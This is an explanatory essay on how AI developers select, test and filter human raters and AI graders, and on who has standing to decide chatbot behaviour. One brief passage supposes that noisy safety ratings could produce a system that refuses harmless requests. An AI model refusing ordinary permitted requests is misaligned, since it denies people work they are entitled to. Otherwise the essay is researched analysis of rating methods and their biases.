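Such a test can show knowledge that a rater's ordinary work never required, such as the ability to follow a mathematical proof, but it shows much less about how carefully someone works from week to week. xAI already had past ratings from the people it tested, and if it relied mainly on the new scores, it ignored much of its best evidence about them. Short notice also favours people who are free that evening.

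A growing industry supplies specialists to AI developers. Mercor, which began as a recruitment company, finds doctors, lawyers, programmers and other professionals. It uses an AI system to interview applicants. Investors valued it at $10 billion in October 2025. Its competitors include Surge AI, Turing and Scale AI.

These suppliers have a commercial reason to emphasise credentials. Customers understand what a panel of cardiologists is, whereas a rater's accuracy score means little to them unless they know how the supplier calculated it. But suppliers can test their experts before admitting them, as Forum AI does.

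A developer that buys ratings from a supplier could ask for each rater's results on gold items as well as their qualifications, and could add gold items of its own. Otherwise it has to trust the supplier's judgement of who is good at the work, and the supplier loses money when it removes experts it has already sold.

### Who stays

A credential can get a rater into the pool, but it does not guarantee that they stay. Developers usually grade working raters by using gold items, measuring agreement with other raters, and checking work manually. Klie and colleagues describe how project managers can use the results to retrain raters, send work back, reward good performance or remove raters.

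Raters may not know how well they are doing. Of the papers Klie and colleagues examined, 13% reported removing raters, but only 8% reported giving them feedback. More projects probably gave feedback without mentioning it. Still, a rater who loses work because of a low score cannot challenge a faulty gold item or correct a misunderstanding without seeing which answers were marked wrong.

Google's raters can lose their jobs with little explanation. Andrew Lauzon joined GlobalLogic in March 2024 and was dismissed by email in August 2025. "I asked for a reason, and they said ramp-down on the project," Lauzon said, as HR Grapevine (2025) reports from an investigation by Wired. More than 200 raters lost their jobs at about that time. The explanation suggests that demand for the work had fallen, in which case neither degrees nor good ratings would have protected them. But workers alleged that GlobalLogic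 regularly cut staff while hiring new people, and Lauzon could not tell from the explanation whether performance had played a part.

Pay, too, depended on more than credentials. According to HR Grapevine, super raters hired through subcontractors reportedly earned $18 to $22 an hour, while those hired directly earned $28 to $32. The Nation (2025) reports that GlobalLogic workers published a letter in April 2025 demanding fairer pay and more job security. Half a dozen people who had worked there, at least one with a doctorate, told The Christian Science Monitor that the company did not treat them as respected professionals.

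These accounts are credible but one-sided. GlobalLogic declined to comment to The Nation, and people who have lost their jobs or are campaigning for better conditions may be less satisfied than the average rater. Several news stories about the dismissals also draw on the same Wired investigation, so they do not confirm one another.

OpenAI surveyed its InstructGPT raters. All 19 who responded said the instructions were clear, and about 90% thought the pay was fair. But the survey was voluntary, and about half the team did not answer. It also excluded applicants who had failed the screening, who would have had the most reason to question how OpenAI set its cutoffs.

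Anthropic's project is a small example of how communication can help both developers and raters. The company invited its selected raters to a Slack channel, where they pointed out that one version of the AI responded more slowly. Mechanical Turk pays by the task, so the slower responses reduced their hourly earnings, and Anthropic raised the rate.

A developer could offer a fair appeal without revealing the whole answer key. It could show a rejected rater a few of the disputed items, ask for their reasons, and have someone who did not write the original answers review them. It could also offer a second test to people near the cutoff. In the earlier example with 50 comparisons, this would give good applicants who failed by bad luck another chance. Each appeal would take staff time, but it might uncover errors in the gold items that would otherwise affect every rater.

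### How AI graders gain authority

The dismissals also raised concerns that the raters had been training their own replacements, as Goreja notes. An AI grader has no degree and usually gains authority much as the applicants for InstructGPT did, by agreeing with people whose judgement the developer already trusts.

Kunilovskaya and colleagues' audit is a well-documented example, because an AI model did most of the reading. Twelve academics, ranging from master's students to professors, recorded details of 72 labelling tasks from 41 papers, such as how the researchers had recruited and paid their raters. At least two people read each paper, discussed their disagreements and asked a third person to decide any they could not resolve. Six AI models then answered the same questions.

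The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the agreed answers 79.9% of the time. Two people working separately had matched each other 79.2% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.606 for the model and 0.585 for the humans. Kunilovskaya and colleagues concluded that the model was about as reliable as a human and used it for the full audit.

That comparison favors the model, because its answers were checked against a corrected answer key, while people's answers were checked against one another's, with mistakes left in. If two people make errors independently on yes-or-no questions, each must be right about 88% of the time for them to agree 79% of the time. By that estimate, a single person was noticeably more accurate than the model. When Kunilovskaya and colleagues compared the model with people's original answers instead, agreement fell to 74.8%.

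The model's lead in alpha also depends on one question, whether a paper reported the raters' country of origin. Hardly any did, and the researchers warn that this makes the human figure unstable. Without that question, alpha averages 0.61 for the humans and 0.60 for the model.

A slightly less accurate grader may still be a sensible choice if it costs much less. The human answer key cost about €6,300 in staff time, or €88 per task, while the full audit with the model cost €8,300, or about €3 per task. No one would have paid for people to read all 1,603 papers at the higher rate. But the cost of human grading also keeps answer keys small. The model could be tested on only 64 tasks, so its score on any one question could easily be ten percentage points too high or too low.

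An AI grader's results also depend on the rules its designers choose. The audit's instructions required the model to mark raters' education as reported whenever a paper described the raters as experts. The share of tasks with reported education rose from 22% to 47% between the two periods, but this rule could account for as many as 147 of the 170 such tasks in the first period and 708 of the 894 in the second. Much of the apparent improvement in reporting may therefore come from counting the rise in expert raters a second time.

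The same thing can happen in matters of judgement. To score well against the strictest psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study, a grader would have to give low marks for "boundaries" to answers that did not say they came from an AI. It would then apply one clinician's standard to every answer it graded, possibly millions, more consistently than the psychiatrist could.

Agreement with experts also cannot identify a grader that is better than they are. If the experts' answer key is right 90% of the time, a perfect grader would score 90%, while one that copied all the experts' mistakes would score 100%. This matters more as AI models overtake specialists on some kinds of question. Where the outcome is known, a developer can test both the experts and the AI grader against it instead.

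Good results on one test give an AI grader authority only for similar work. Kunilovskaya and colleagues recommend that researchers who use AI graders report the exact model and version, the instructions and the settings, because any of these can change the answers. A developer who updates the model or rewrites the instructions has a new grader and needs to test it before relying on the old one's record.

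## How the choice of raters skews what a model learns

Developers mostly screen raters to get rid of careless people. If they screen by agreement, they can also remove careful people who see some questions differently, and a model trained on the remaining ratings will learn that almost nobody holds the minority view. Selecting raters by credentials can also skew the data, because people with the same training often share tastes that others don't.

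### A careful minority and a 75% cutoff

Suppose 100 raters take a test of 20 comparisons between two answers, and the developer keeps those who match the majority's choice at least 75% of the time. OpenAI looked for the same level of agreement between InstructGPT's raters and its own researchers. Thirty of the 100 hold a minority view that makes them prefer the other answer in 5 of the comparisons. All the raters are equally careful and click the answer they really prefer 90% of the time. Majority raters therefore match the majority's choice 90% of the time on all 20 comparisons. Minority raters match it 90% of the time on the 15 uncontested comparisons but only 10% of the time on the other 5, so they average 70%, which is below the developer's threshold.

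On a test this short, a minority rater has a 37% chance of passing, compared with 99% for a majority rater. A longer test would measure agreement more precisely and therefore exclude more minority raters. With 100 items in the same proportions, about 6% of minority raters would pass.

If the cutoff removes all 30, recorded support for the majority's choice on the contested items rises from 66% to 90%, and the reward gap that a Bradley–Terry model learns rises from 0.66 to 2.20. If 11 of the 30 get through, about as many as would pass a single 20-item test, support is 79% and the gap is 1.32.

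Training then magnifies the gap. With beta at 5 and two answers that start out equally likely, ideal training on the unfiltered ratings would make the system give the minority's preferred answer about once in 29 times. With the filtered ratings, that would fall to about once in 59,000. Keeping the minority raters therefore gives their view a proportionate share of the answers only when beta is 1.

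Collecting more ratings from the same pool would not help, because a steady shift in one direction does not average out. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) calculates how such a shift changes the reward gap. The paper is about whether stress affects raters' preferences, which nobody has yet tested, but the arithmetic is the same whatever the cause. Moving support for a response from 50% to 53% adds 0.12 to the reward gap. The same three-point shift adds 0.39 when support is already at 90%, so a shift has the most effect when few raters dissent.

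A cutoff can have the same effect without removing anyone. Raters in the minority may learn to give the expected answer on the contested items, as some may have done on Community Notes, and recorded support would again be 90%. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 346 papers on data labelling and concluded that workers in insecure jobs often put compliance before honest judgement to avoid losing money.

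### What spam filters remove

To see whom such filters remove in practice, researchers need data that still includes known spammers. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues considered 22 datasets for *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) but could use only two. In the first, DICES-350, 123 people judged the same 350 items for harmful language, and earlier quality checks had identified 19 of them (15%) as spammers. In the second, 207 workers on Mechanical Turk answered 16 questions about their experiences of the work, and 40 of them (19%) were spammers.

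Fleisig and colleagues compared three ways to filter raters. The first used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each rater agreed with each of the others. The second, CrowdTruth, also scores raters on agreement but penalizes disagreement less on ambiguous items. The third, MACE, estimates how often a rater gives the true answer instead of following a habit, such as always clicking the same button. The researchers ranked the raters with each filter and removed more and more of them from the bottom of the list.

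On the workers' survey, no filter distinguished spammers from genuine raters better than assuming everyone was genuine. On DICES-350, Cohen's kappa and MACE beat that assumption when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and did best at 2% to 4%, about three to five people. As the filters removed more raters, they increasingly removed genuine ones who disagreed with the rest, and the average ratings moved away from the average for all genuine raters. CrowdTruth reduced the variety of opinion most.

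Most spammers gave much the same pattern of answers as genuine raters. The spammers who stood out tended to repeat one answer, but filters based on agreement work best on people who click at random. When the researchers simulated spammers who always gave the most common answer, Cohen's kappa and CrowdTruth failed to detect them. The 20-item test has the same weakness. If the majority prefers the longer answer in 16 of the 20 comparisons, someone who always picks the longer one without reading scores 80% and passes.

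Fleisig and colleagues used only two datasets, and some of the people marked as spammers may have been genuine raters, which would make the filters look worse than they are. They also tested only filters that use the ratings themselves, and filters that use response times or questions with known answers might work better. For tasks where opinions vary, they recommend using rating-based filters to remove fewer than 5% of raters.

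### What majority votes discard

Even a developer who keeps every rater can underrepresent the minority's view when combining votes. If five randomly chosen raters judge each contested item in the example and the developer records only the majority verdict, recorded support rises from 66% to 78% on average.

Pandya, Moosavi and Maynard (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Label Aggregation on Minority Voices*, studied two datasets of social media posts that people had labelled for sexism. From each, they sampled 100 posts on which the raters disagreed, and an expert judged whether the minority's label was a valid point of view or a mistake. The expert considered 76% of the disagreements valid in one dataset and 69% in the other.

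"Valid" here means that someone could justify the label, and even by that fairly low standard, a quarter to a third of the disagreements were mistakes. In the dataset with the 76% figure, most valid disagreements arose because raters had to pick one label when several fitted, for example when a post both insulted and dehumanised women. Letting raters choose two labels would solve much of that problem.

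That dataset divides sexist posts into 11 types. Five of the subtler or more harmful types, including threats and condescension, made up 11% of labels under majority voting and 26% when Pandya and colleagues took the least popular label for each post. Part of that difference is automatic, since taking the least popular label favors types that few people choose, whether or not those labels are right. When an expert settled the disagreements, the five types made up 12% of labels, so the expert would not have chosen most of the extra labels.

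Pandya and colleagues then trained two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on each version of the labels. In the other dataset, 31% of the test posts were labeled sexist under majority voting and 34% under the least popular labels. The models' predictions differed much more. BERT classified 31% of posts as sexist after training on the majority's labels and 43% after training on the minority's, while RoBERTa classified 28% and 49%. But the models trained on minority labels were less accurate, scoring 68 or 69 out of 100 on a common measure, compared with 83 or 84 for those trained on majority labels. Some of the amplification may therefore come from inconsistent labels rather than a viewpoint the models learned. The amplification was also less clear in the dataset with 11 types.

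### From ratings to a chatbot's answers

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, studied this effect in models that write answers. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate responses to prompts about gender on five qualities, including toxicity. About three people rated each response, and their scores differed in roughly 85% of cases. The researchers then trained seven language models on the toxicity ratings, combined in five ways, and used another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the results.

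| Ratings used for training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement between raters contains useful information. The top and bottom rows are weak evidence for this, because keeping every rating gives a model about three times as many examples, while requiring unanimity discards most of the responses. Comparing averages with majority votes is fairer, since both give at most one rating per response, and averages still reduced toxicity more. When one of three people finds a response very toxic, their rating moves the average but can't change the majority's verdict.

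The researchers also trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings were less toxic than those trained on men's, by 0.035. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on white raters' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black raters'. These effects are smaller than the 0.084 gain from keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote.

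The results for emotional awareness also depend on what the AI grader counts as emotional awareness. Conservative and Black raters tended to see more of it in the original responses than liberal and white raters did. If the grader shared the stricter standard of the liberal and white raters, models trained on conservative or Black raters' ratings would lose points for reflecting what those raters valued.

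### How professional training changes preferences

Choosing raters by profession can reverse the preference a model learns. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 people trained in leading creative writing programmes and 516 other college-educated readers to compare short literary passages. Trained writers wrote some of the passages and AI models from 2024 wrote the rest, but the raters did not know which were which.

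When the models worked only from instructions and examples, the published odds ratios imply that trained readers chose the AI passage for quality about 27% of the time and general readers about 57%. A Bradley–Terry model would put the human writing ahead by 1.02 log-odds if it learned from the trained readers, and the AI writing ahead by 0.30 if it learned from the general readers. Two developers could therefore train their systems in opposite directions just by hiring different raters. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) reports a similar divide, with expert judges preferring human writing in 82.7% of comparisons and lay judges in 44.0%.

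The divide depended on what people were comparing. After Chakrabarty and colleagues trained a model further on one author's complete works, both trained readers (58% to 42%) and other readers (70% to 30%) preferred its passages to the human ones. This was partly because the extra training removed clichés that the trained readers disliked.

It's hard to say which group a developer should have listened to. The trained readers may have favoured a style they had all learned, since they had written the human passages, although nobody judged their own. They also agreed with one another much more than the general readers did (kappa 0.41 versus 0.08), so screening raters by agreement would favour the trained readers even if the general readers had varied tastes rather than poor judgement.

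The value of professional knowledge is clearer in medicine. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians rated AI models' answers to patients' questions and found clear differences in accuracy and potential harm, while ten laypeople rated all the models favourably. The experiment was very small, but a reward model trained on the laypeople's ratings would have had little basis for scoring the safer answers higher.

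Other differences between experts and laypeople may matter less in training. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) reports that crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than trained experts on 18 of 21 aspects of empathy. If crowdworkers rate every answer a point higher than experts do, they will still prefer the same one when they compare two answers. Their leniency would affect a model only if the developer trained it on the scores themselves, or mixed the two groups' scores.

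Some projects choose raters by credential and then drop the samples they disagree on. *Omni-Reward* (2025), a dataset for reward models, took its preferences from a small group of PhD students and dropped 15% of the samples because the students could not agree. Each comparison came with written criteria, which leaves less room for personal taste. But the dataset can't be used to test how a reward model handles the cases that even this narrow group disagreed on.

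### Age, language and volunteers

Even if a developer dropped all entry requirements, the people who turned up would not represent everyone. Tournesol is a platform where volunteers compare online videos to help decide which ones algorithms should recommend. In *Tournesol* (2021), its founders Hoang, Faucon and colleagues expected young, male, "technology-savvy" people to be overrepresented. The platform also verified people through email addresses from trusted organisations, such as universities, to keep out fake accounts, and the founders acknowledged that this excluded most potential contributors.

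Hoang and colleagues considered giving extra voting power to people from underrepresented groups. If women made up 20 of 100 volunteers and half the population, each woman's vote would need four times the weight of a man's. The result would be about as precise as one from 64 equally weighted people. It would also represent women accurately only if those who volunteer think like those who don't.

The age of raters can noticeably change how models rank. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, had 23,404 people in the United States and Britain compare 28 AI models. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. A model from the French company Mistral came second among British adults under 35 and tenth among those 55 and over. Many of the lower-ranked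 models were too close to separate, so some of these differences are probably due to chance. The researchers work for Prolific, which sells access to research participants and benefits if developers want more varied raters.

Demographic quotas would capture only some of these differences. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (Fleisig, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) cites studies of hate speech in which education and gender were poor predictors of disagreement, but race and people's opinions about whether toxic content online is a problem helped predict it. It also describes Venezuelan workers whose image labels looked wrong because the Spanish words covered slightly different objects from the English ones. An agreement check would treat those labels as errors, and a clearer translation might fix them.

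Developers also can't rely on a model to imitate people missing from the rater pool. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that reward models matched several demographic groups' opinions poorly and that prompting them to take a group's perspective did not solve the problem. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that asking AI judges to rate as members of a group raised or lowered their ratings in ways that had little to do with the group's actual views.

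### Why developers still need to filter

Spam rates of 15% and 19% are high enough to justify some filtering. Raters can also paste both answers into a chatbot and submit its choice. Those ratings may be consistent and close to the majority's, so agreement tests could easily miss them.

The harm from spam depends on the task. If 15% of raters in the original example click at random, recorded support on the contested items falls from 66% to about 64%, and the reward gap falls from 0.66 to 0.56. Removing the minority distorts the gap much more, raising it to 2.20.

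Spam matters far more when raters are looking for something rare. Suppose 2% of answers are dangerous, honest raters always rate correctly, and 15% of raters choose between "safe" and "dangerous" at random. About 80% of the "dangerous" ratings would then be on harmless answers. A developer who kept every rating to protect minority opinions could end up with a system that refuses harmless requests.

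Correcting ratings is riskier than removing raters. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a method that reverses a recorded preference when reward models disagree with it, and reports high human agreement with the final version. But people agreed with only 57% of the reversals made with an older reward model, so a developer who relied on that model would have replaced many genuine preferences with their opposites.

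### Comparing the remedies

Developers can reduce the damage by choosing better test items. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* points to tests made only of clear-cut items, on which reasonable disagreement seems impossible. Developers can also check whether raters answer repeated items consistently. This table gives each person's chance of passing three such tests, all with a 75% cutoff. In the second test, the longer answer is the right one on 8 of the 15 items.

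| Test | Majority rater | Minority rater | Clicks at random | Always picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on all 20 items | 99% | 37% | 2% | 100% |
| Agreement on 15 clear-cut items | 94% | 94% | 2% | 0% |
| Same choice on 20 repeated items | 86% | 86% | 2% | 100% |

Clear-cut items work best here, but only if the developer knows which ones they are. They test only whether a rater is paying attention, so a developer who needs raters with medical knowledge would have to test for that too.

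Repeated items don't require an answer key, but real people may be less consistent than the raters in this example. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days and preferred the same side only 68% of the time. A rater that consistent would have about a 34% chance of passing the repeat test. People repeated 74% of their strong preferences and 59% of their slight ones, so developers should repeat pairs with a clear difference or lower the cutoff.

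Filtering raters by consistency can also change the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* reports that, in 18.6% of cases, removing the less consistent raters from one dataset reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful. The more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Perhaps they had thought harder about harm, but someone who gives nearly everything a score of 100 will also look consistent. Demographic traits barely predicted consistency, which suggests this check is less likely than an agreement test to exclude a particular group. Nobody yet knows whether filtering this way produces better reward models.

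Some projects combine several kinds of evidence before removing a rater. *PhyGround* (2026), which collected ratings of AI-generated videos, removed people only when several warning signs coincided, such as giving every aspect of a video the same score and never pressing play. Disagreeing with other raters was one of the signs but not enough alone. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) asked raters to explain 28% of their choices in writing, and removed more than 350 people who had failed multiple checks. Written reasons let careful dissenters show their thinking, but they favour people who write well, and a chatbot can now produce them easily.

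A developer can use these checks and still keep the spread of ratings. It could screen out inattentive people with clear-cut items, then train on every remaining rating or on averages instead of majority votes. In the example, about 94% of each group would pass, and recorded support on the contested items would stay at 66%.

Pandya and colleagues recommend comparing the labels that different methods produce before choosing one. Developers could test a filter the same way, by comparing the results with and without the raters it would remove. If those raters were clicking at random, removing them should raise agreement on nearly every item. In the 20-item example, removing the minority raises agreement on 5 items and leaves the other 15 unchanged, which is a strong sign that the filter has removed a point of view.

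## Who has the standing to decide how an AI system behaves

Whether a degree requirement or an accuracy score is a fair way to select raters depends on what the raters are there to do, because either can remove a point of view from the ratings. A company that wants its chatbot to follow a house style has no reason to keep raters who dislike that style. But a company that says the public chose its chatbot's rules has to keep the people who objected to them.

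### Three roles for raters

Coyne describes three roles for raters, who can extend the developer's own judgement to cases it has no time to consider, supply evidence about something it doesn't know, or hold authority as representatives of the public. The role matters most when the raters and the developer disagree. A developer that wants raters to extend its judgement can overrule them freely, because it is trying to apply its own view. If the raters supply evidence, the developer would be irrational to ignore them, though better evidence may outweigh theirs. If they hold authority, the developer has a reason to do what they decide even if it thinks they are wrong.

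Coyne also separates evidence about facts from evidence about what a community thinks, because they call for different raters and different checks.

| What raters do | Whom to pick | How to check them | How to combine their ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the developer's judgement | People likely to answer as the developer would | Agreement with the developer's answers or with one another | One verdict per item is usually enough |
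| Supply evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | Agreement with one another | One verdict per item is usually enough |
| Supply evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither gold items nor agreement | Record the share on each side |
| Hold authority | A random, representative sample | Neither gold items nor agreement | Whatever is fair, perhaps majority rule |

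When a developer wants raters to apply its own judgement, their best qualification is a record of matching its answers. A degree helps only if people who hold it tend to think like the developer. For questions of fact, relevant credentials and track records both count. Agreement with the developer is a weak check on factual accuracy, so the developer should compare raters' answers with known outcomes where they exist.

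When raters' opinions are used as evidence of what a community thinks, requiring a degree makes the sample less representative, and a rater who disagrees with the rest hasn't made a mistake. A track record is useful only for picking people who are good at predicting the community's views.

Neither credentials nor a track record gives a rater more authority as a representative. Someone who has correctly judged 500 proofs has no more right than their neighbour to decide whether a chatbot should take sides on abortion. The developer can still use questions with clear-cut answers to check that raters are paying attention.

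In Coyne's view, this kind of authority belongs to a random or representative group of raters, a "mini-legislature", rather than to any single rater, and probably only if the developer has agreed to be bound by the group's decisions. Random selection can miss small minorities, so a developer might reserve some places for them. For example, a random panel of 100 has about a 13% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 2% of the population.

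The developer would still choose the questions and how to combine the answers. Coyne replies that governments also set up independent agencies and then don't interfere with them. But a law usually protects such an agency, while a panel of raters might have only the developer's promise.

Coyne would match the role to the question. The developer can decide matters of style, because a company has some claim over how its product speaks. Knowledgeable raters should judge whether a drug dose is correct, and evidence about community opinion should settle whether quoting a song's offensive lyrics is acceptable. Representatives should decide politically controversial matters.

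Coyne would have representatives decide, for example, whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. Coyne gives them this decision even though the result is a fact, because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. That seems to give them too much power. Representatives could reasonably decide how far a chatbot should go into electoral disputes, but a majority that could make it withhold an official result could also make it hide other inconvenient facts.

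Coyne recommends collecting ratings separately for each quality, such as accuracy or tone. Someone must then decide how much each quality counts, for example when a medical answer is accurate but cold. Coyne points out that the same three roles are available for that decision. If the developer decides alone, it keeps much of the authority even when it defers to raters on every quality.

### Conflicting roles and borrowed authority

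Some rater roles are incompatible. A developer can't give raters authority over itself while selecting them for agreeing with it and overruling them when they don't. Raters who try to match both the developer's view of harm and the truth about harm will have trouble doing either, unless the two coincide. Coyne allows an exception when the developer itself aims to follow an outside standard, such as what a community finds offensive, in which case it should pick raters who know that standard.

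Evidence and authority can combine, as they do in a jury. People have reason to accept a verdict partly because trials tend to find the truth and partly because courts choose jurors at random.

Coyne finds minor conflicts in the projects that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2022. OpenAI's researchers wrote that "we are aligning to our preferences", but they also asked applicants which groups' sensitive speech they could recognise, as if they wanted independent evidence. Coyne doubts that any coherent mixture of rater roles explains this. But the question seems consistent with OpenAI's stated aim, because a company that wants to avoid offending groups it knows little about can serve its own preferences by hiring people who know them better. Testing those applicants against the researchers' own labels for sensitive speech is harder to defend, since the test could reject people for knowing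 something the researchers didn't.

Anthropic let raters interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves but discussed hard cases with them on Slack. Coyne thinks these discussions made their judgement less independent, though they may have been necessary in practice.

Unclear instructions can mix the roles by accident. Some of OpenAI's instructions told raters to ensure that outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless, without specifying whose standard to use. One rater may follow company policy while another follows their conscience, and the reward model learns a blend of standards that nobody chose. Coyne suggests that this partly explains why raters often disagree so much.

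A developer can also shift blame by misdescribing the raters' role, which Coyne calls "responsibility laundering". A developer that really defers to experts or to a representative panel can fairly say that it had good reason not to interfere, and one that only claims to defer can use the same excuse while keeping control.

Suppose a company hires only psychiatrists who like its draft policy on how its chatbot handles self-harm, drops two who later object, and then says that independent psychiatrists set the policy. If the policy hurts someone, the psychiatrists will seem to share the blame for a decision the company made. Choosing raters by track record can hide the company's role in the same way, because a formula sounds impartial even when the company wrote all the test questions and answers used to score the raters. Outsiders can test such claims by asking what happened when the raters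 and the company last disagreed.

The question of standing also arises when developers replace human raters with AI. In a method called constitutional AI, people write principles that an AI model uses to judge answers, so authority lies largely with whoever writes the principles. This is usually the developer, but Coyne describes a variant in which a representative group of outsiders chooses the principles.

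### How outsiders can judge experts

A developer who hires cardiologists as raters usually can't tell which of them is right about a difficult case. Members of the public have the same problem when the developer asks them to trust its raters. Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between experts: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, assessments of their competence (including credentials), signs of bias, and their track records.

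A layperson may notice that one expert answers every objection while the other doesn't, though this can also be a sign of a practised debater. Bias is often easier to check. Goldman cites a study of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Raters paid by the company whose product they judge may face similar pressure.

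Goldman treats a credential as a form of agreement, because examiners pass students who have mastered the methods and accept the claims that the examiners consider fundamental. A credential is only as reliable as the people who award it, and a profession whose members all share a bias will pass it on through its credentials. Agreement among people with the same credential may also be weaker evidence than it seems.

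Suppose expert X endorses a claim H, and then expert Y does too. Together, their endorsements multiply the odds that H is true by

$$\frac{P(X\mid H)}{P(X\mid \text{not }H)}\times\frac{P(Y\mid X,H)}{P(Y\mid X,\text{not }H)}$$

If X endorses 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, X's endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4. If an equally good expert who judges independently also endorses it, the odds are multiplied by 4 again, for a total of 16. A disciple who always repeats X adds nothing, so the total stays at 4. If a second expert, Y, goes along with X's endorsement 90% of the time when X is right and 60% when X is wrong, Y's endorsement multiplies the odds by 1.5, for a total of 6. Y's agreement adds evidence only if Y would sometimes have caught X's mistake. A developer who hires ten raters from one training programme should ask whether they would catch each other's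 mistakes.

Goldman thinks track records may be a layperson's best evidence. A layperson who can't judge an expert's claim when it is made can sometimes check it later, because some questions become easier to answer over time. In 2001, only an expert could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether it happens. A driver who can't diagnose a fault can still tell whether the mechanic's repair worked.

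A track record can't show whether a rater has good judgment if the results of the rater's choices never become known. Nobody may ever learn, for example, whether a different reply would have served a distressed user better. Even when results are known, the person deciding which rater to trust may not have access to them. Goldman gives the example of a juror, who can't leave the trial to look up the expert witnesses' past results.

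Track records can also make credentials more trustworthy. If some experts have proved themselves on questions that laypeople could eventually check, their opinions of other experts deserve some trust, and their students probably have similar skills. This is a reason to trust a chemistry degree that would not apply to a qualification in good taste.

### Why knowing better doesn't make someone the boss

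Even if a developer finds the best judges of how a chatbot should behave, it still needs a reason why their judgement should bind anyone else. In *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), a post for Cato Unbound, the political philosopher David Estlund asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" He calls it a fallacy to assume that expertise is enough to give someone authority over others.

Estlund (2009) argues in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* that a doctor's right to treat us comes mainly from our consent. The doctor's expertise is a good reason to consent, but it doesn't replace consent. Estlund also argues that if knowing the truth gave people the right to rule, anyone who accepted that principle would have to accept rule by whichever religion was true, even if they believed that religion was false.

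In a follow-up post, *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund says that the question "What makes you boss?" can have a good answer. For political power, Estlund requires a justification that is acceptable to every "qualified" point of view. Crazy or vicious views, such as the belief that one race should rule the others, don't count as qualified, but views that are merely mistaken do.

Estlund's *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003) applies this test to John Stuart Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. ("Epistocracy" means rule by those who know.) Estlund grants that a better-educated population would govern itself more wisely, other things being equal. But its educated members may differ from the rest in other ways that cancel out the benefit, for example if the people who sought an education were also more racist.

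A government could correct for known differences by choosing a group of educated people with the right mix of race, class and gender. But other biases are hard to measure, and some may not have occurred to anyone. Estlund argues that people can reasonably worry about them, given the history of such schemes, which includes the literacy tests that kept Black Americans in the South from voting. If reasonable people can hold this worry, correct or not, the claim that the educated are wiser can't justify giving them more power.

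The same argument applies to a developer that lets only graduates decide what counts as offensive. Even if the developer balanced them by age, sex and race, people could still reasonably suspect that university had given the graduates a shared outlook. The argument is much weaker when chemistry graduates check chemistry answers, because a developer can measure how often they are right.

Estlund also rejects extra votes for victims of injustice, since their insight into injustice may come with other distortions. A developer can accept this and still follow Coyne in valuing the insight of the people a decision may harm, by treating their reports as especially good evidence of harm without giving them more votes on what to do about it.

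Estlund's argument is about laws, which the state enforces. Someone who dislikes a chatbot's manner can switch to another, so its developer has less to justify. The argument applies more strongly if a government uses the model to decide who gets benefits, or if a few models with similar training answer most people's questions.

Thomas Mulligan objects that Estlund's test would also rule out democracy and every other plausible system. Estlund defends democracy by arguing that it needs only a procedure that does better than tossing a coin, without any claim that one group is wiser than another. He thinks all qualified views can accept this, but it is uncertain whether they would, and the same uncertainty would affect a random panel of raters.

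*Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that Estlund's argument rules out only some forms of rule by experts, but gives another reason why experts may deserve no extra power. The way people make a decision can affect which options they have. Experts might choose the best of a poor set of options and still end up with a worse one than other people who choose the second best of a good set. In AI training, an open pool of raters might raise problems that a panel of specialists would never consider.

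According to *Authority and Expertise*, following experts is useful only if people can identify them and understand their recommendations more reliably than they could judge the matter themselves. In a diverse society, people may have good reason to trust different experts, so no single group has authority over everyone.

### The case for excluding the incompetent

The philosopher Jason Brennan defends epistocracy but agrees that knowing more doesn't give anyone the right to rule. In *Return of the Philosopher King?*, a post on Bleeding Heart Libertarians, he argues only that people who are ignorant or unreasonable about politics shouldn't have power over others. On this view, excluding them or reducing their influence is legitimate even if no one has shown that experts deserve to be in charge.

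The argument rests on what Brennan calls the competence principle. *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) states that people who impose a high-stakes decision on others by force must be competent and reasonable, and must decide in a competent and reasonable way. Practical Ethics' *Who Should be Allowed to Vote?* illustrates this with a jury that convicts a woman because she is Romanian. The verdict would lack authority, and there would probably be a retrial. Brennan argues that citizens have the same claim against an incompetent electorate as a defendant has against such a jury.

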